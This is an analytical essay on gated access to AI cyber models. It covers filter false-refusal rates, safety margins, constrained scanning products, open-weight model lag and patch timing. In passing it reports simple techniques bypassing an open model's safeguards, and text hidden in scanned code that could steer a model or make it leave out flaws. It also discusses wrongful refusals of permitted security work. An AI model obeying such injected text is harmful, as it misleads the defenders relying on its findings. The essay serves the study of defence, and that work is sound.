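Developers publish few error rates for their filters, and most available figures measure something else. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the clearest figure, putting wrongful refusals by Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that Anthropic researchers described in 2025, at about 0.5% of queries. Even at this rate, someone who sends 50 requests has a 22% chance (1 − 0.995^50) of at least one wrongful refusal, if errors are independent. A security tester would probably be wrongly refused more often, because so many of her requests resemble attacks.

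According to Forrester, Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Anthropic trained a filter after the export-control order, but the success rate it gave for that filter covers only one reported technique. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

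Some of these mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. An attacker who finds a small gap in the filter then tends to reach only material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For biology, it started with a very broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to let more harmless questions through.

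Anthropic warns members of its cyber programme that their permitted work may still be blocked, but doesn't say how often. The example company could estimate its own rate by recording every refusal its testers receive for a month, having a second tester judge which requests were within the tier, and dividing the number of wrongful refusals by the number of permitted requests.

Safeguards also vary greatly between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so independent replication would be useful.

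### Products that never expose the model

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harmful work. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic applied this idea to its own code-scanning product, Claude Security:

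1. An administrator of a Claude Enterprise account turns the product on, and a user chooses a store of code to scan.
2. Mythos 5 looks for flaws in the code.
3. The user receives a list of findings, each with its type, a confidence rating, a severity rating and a suggested fix.
4. To apply a fix, the user opens Claude Code, which runs on whichever models the company already has.
5. A person reviews and approves every patch.

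The user benefits from Mythos 5 but cannot send it a request for an exploit. At the example company, developers approved only for ordinary use could scan the company's code this way without joining the security team's tier.

Security firms can build similar products for their own customers. Anthropic's three kinds of outside offering, described earlier, differ mainly in who instructs the model.

| Offering | Who instructs the model | What the customer receives | How it could go wrong |
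|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | A careless or dishonest employee |
| Constrained product | Software with a fixed task | A patch, an alert or another set output | Text hidden in the customer's data steers the model, or the output itself helps an attacker |
| Unconstrained product | The customer | The model's own answers | The customer asks for an exploit |

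Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products only at the Defense Access level and only with data retention. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lets partners such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into security products and managed services.

A constrained product can still help an attacker, because just knowing about a flaw is valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. It says Claude Security scans "code you own", but its announcement doesn't describe any check of ownership. Much commercial software also contains open-source code that anyone may copy and scan, and a list of unfixed flaws in a popular library would interest criminals as much as the library's maintainers.

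The fixed output gives some protection against hidden text in the scanned code, because an attacker who steered the model would have to fit the result into a format designed for patches. But as with the example company's own scanner, the text could still make the model leave out a serious flaw, and here the customer would have no conversation to check for signs of trouble.

These products are also less useful when a defender doesn't know in advance what she needs. During the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse unfamiliar data and follow up what they found. A product that returns only patches couldn't have done this. Some defenders will therefore always need direct access, and the developer will have to vet them.

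### Can access rules resolve the dual-use dilemma?

Wybitul illustrates the dual-use dilemma with a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The same answer could help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike, and either could invent a reassuring story about who they are.

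He proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and requiring a form of proof for each, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer in one of these categories, the system checks whether the user has supplied that proof. If the software can't classify an answer with confidence, it could let the model write the answer but keep a fuller log and review the answer before the user sees it.

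Wybitul says access controls can only improve matters for requests that are already refused, because honest users gain a way to get an answer and nobody else loses anything. Other requests get an answer today but perhaps shouldn't. He accepts that restricting these would inconvenience honest users, who would have to go through a new check. He estimates that the inconvenience would be small in biology, because only 0.85% of queries would be affected even if every question about pathogens required verification.

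The first part is too optimistic. Refusing everyone gives malicious users nothing, while vetting let in five of them in the earlier example. Wybitul expects strict checks to deter the "overwhelming majority" of adversaries, which still leaves some. Opening a category to approved users therefore risks helping some malicious ones, but this may be worthwhile if many defenders need the answers. The 0.85% figure is also an average over all users, so a microbiologist might face a check on most of her questions.

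Developers have gone furthest with this idea in cybersecurity. There were signs of it in biology too, since Forrester listed approved biology researchers among those who could use Mythos 5 in June.

Supporters of differential access instead aim to give defenders an advantage over attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a scheme in which most users get a model that filters out dual-use requests, such as those for exploits, but verified researchers can make such requests. The scheme requires accurate filters that are hard to bypass and a way to identify researchers and monitor their use. The 2026 programmes follow much the same plan.

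Critics point to three general limits. People can divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. Anyone can use an open-weight model without passing a developer's checks. Access rules have no effect on a stolen model, which is why developers also restrict what their own staff can do with the weights.

Wybitul has a partial answer to the first. If the system refuses doubtful requests by default, an attacker needs real credentials as well as clever wording. But he concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that honest researchers also need. In those cases, no way of sorting the answers would separate attackers from honest researchers.

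Open-weight models raise questions of both fairness and security. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. These groups are the most likely to struggle to meet the entry conditions for the higher tiers. Critics replied that Z.ai's safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

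Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that even Z.ai delayed publishing its model's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai and Anthropic therefore agree that some defenders should get access first, but they disagree about how long everyone else should wait and whether the most capable version should ever be free to download.

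Saxe takes the criticism further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task, so criminals could gain a great deal from a private agent that is merely good at many tasks. On this view, developers are guarding the most capable models while less capable ones that anyone can run do more to change crime. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* lends some support to this, reporting that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

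### How far behind the free models are

Supporters of restricted access can reply that restrictions don't have to work forever to be useful. If they keep an ability from attackers until free models have it too, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. The value of this argument depends on how long that takes.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar gap. The latest estimate,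 from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on work with Jaeho Lee at the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Published in 2026 | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, through The Decoder | April | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| AISI, short tasks | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
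| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 and concluded from this that open models were catching up. The October figure is no lower than AISI's July range, but the two groups used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show that the trend has stopped.

The estimates also disagree about whether the public already has abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a sign that such abilities reached the public about five months after that announcement. But if Barry counts from mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview.

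Two tests from the autumn support opposite conclusions. In the first, the evaluation company Vals had models attack simulated corporate networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average, while OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Sol.

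Cheap attempts don't help if a model fails every time. In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron gave several models a working exploit for a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites, and asked them to adapt it to an isolated test site. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 hadn't succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open models never completed the first step. This was one task, set by a company that sells security services. Together with the Vals result, it suggests that open models are close to the restricted ones on ordinary attacks but further behind on the hardest, which the restrictions are mainly meant to prevent.

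### Are a few months enough?

Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate from the day they get a restricted model, and each flaw takes d months to fix and for users to install the fix. If free models catch up after L months, the share of flaws closed in time is:

share closed in time = (L − d) / L

If d is greater than L, the share is zero.

| Time to fix and install | Free models catch up after 4 months | After 7 months |
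|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 86% |
| 3 months | 25% | 57% |
| 6 months | 0% | 14% |

The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag matters a great deal to organisations that patch slowly but much less to those that patch quickly. So a company that cuts its patching time from three months to one gains more than it would from three extra months of restricted access.

The PHP flaw shows the benefit and the limit of a head start. According to Hacktron, a skilled researcher found it using GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's Daybreak programme and worked with PHP's maintainers to fix it before the public knew. But some systems will stay unpatched for months or years because their owners lack staff or can't accept the interruption. Attackers can also learn where to look from the published fix. By 26 October Hacktron had seen many attempts to use the flaw but no convincing public evidence of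 mass break-ins. It suggests two reasons: stolen data is hard to turn into money, and the open models that attackers can use freely aren't yet good enough to adapt the exploit.

Finding flaws faster helps only if people can keep up with fixing them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October that strained emergency response teams. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs, but it could equally mean that repair is now the bottleneck. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security is partly aimed at this problem, but it provides credits for using Claude, which don't give volunteer maintainers more hours to review patches.

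Defenders can get a new head start each time a developer gives them a model first, because they can use it to search for flaws that the free models of the day would miss. If free models consistently lag by five months, defenders would stay that far ahead as long as developers keep restricting new models at release and the restrictions hold. If access to Mythos-level abilities leaks in the first week, as it reportedly did in April, some attackers get the same head start.

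Restrictions should also loosen as free models improve, because a block on something anyone can download mostly hinders honest users. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, for example, aim to block the discovery of software flaws only when other widely available models couldn't find them. Its draft scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards works similarly. A technique that made a model reveal Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

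The case for delay is weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but if a free model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, five months' warning might not be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. So a developer that expects free models to catch up in biology can't count on a short head start to make releasing those abilities safe.
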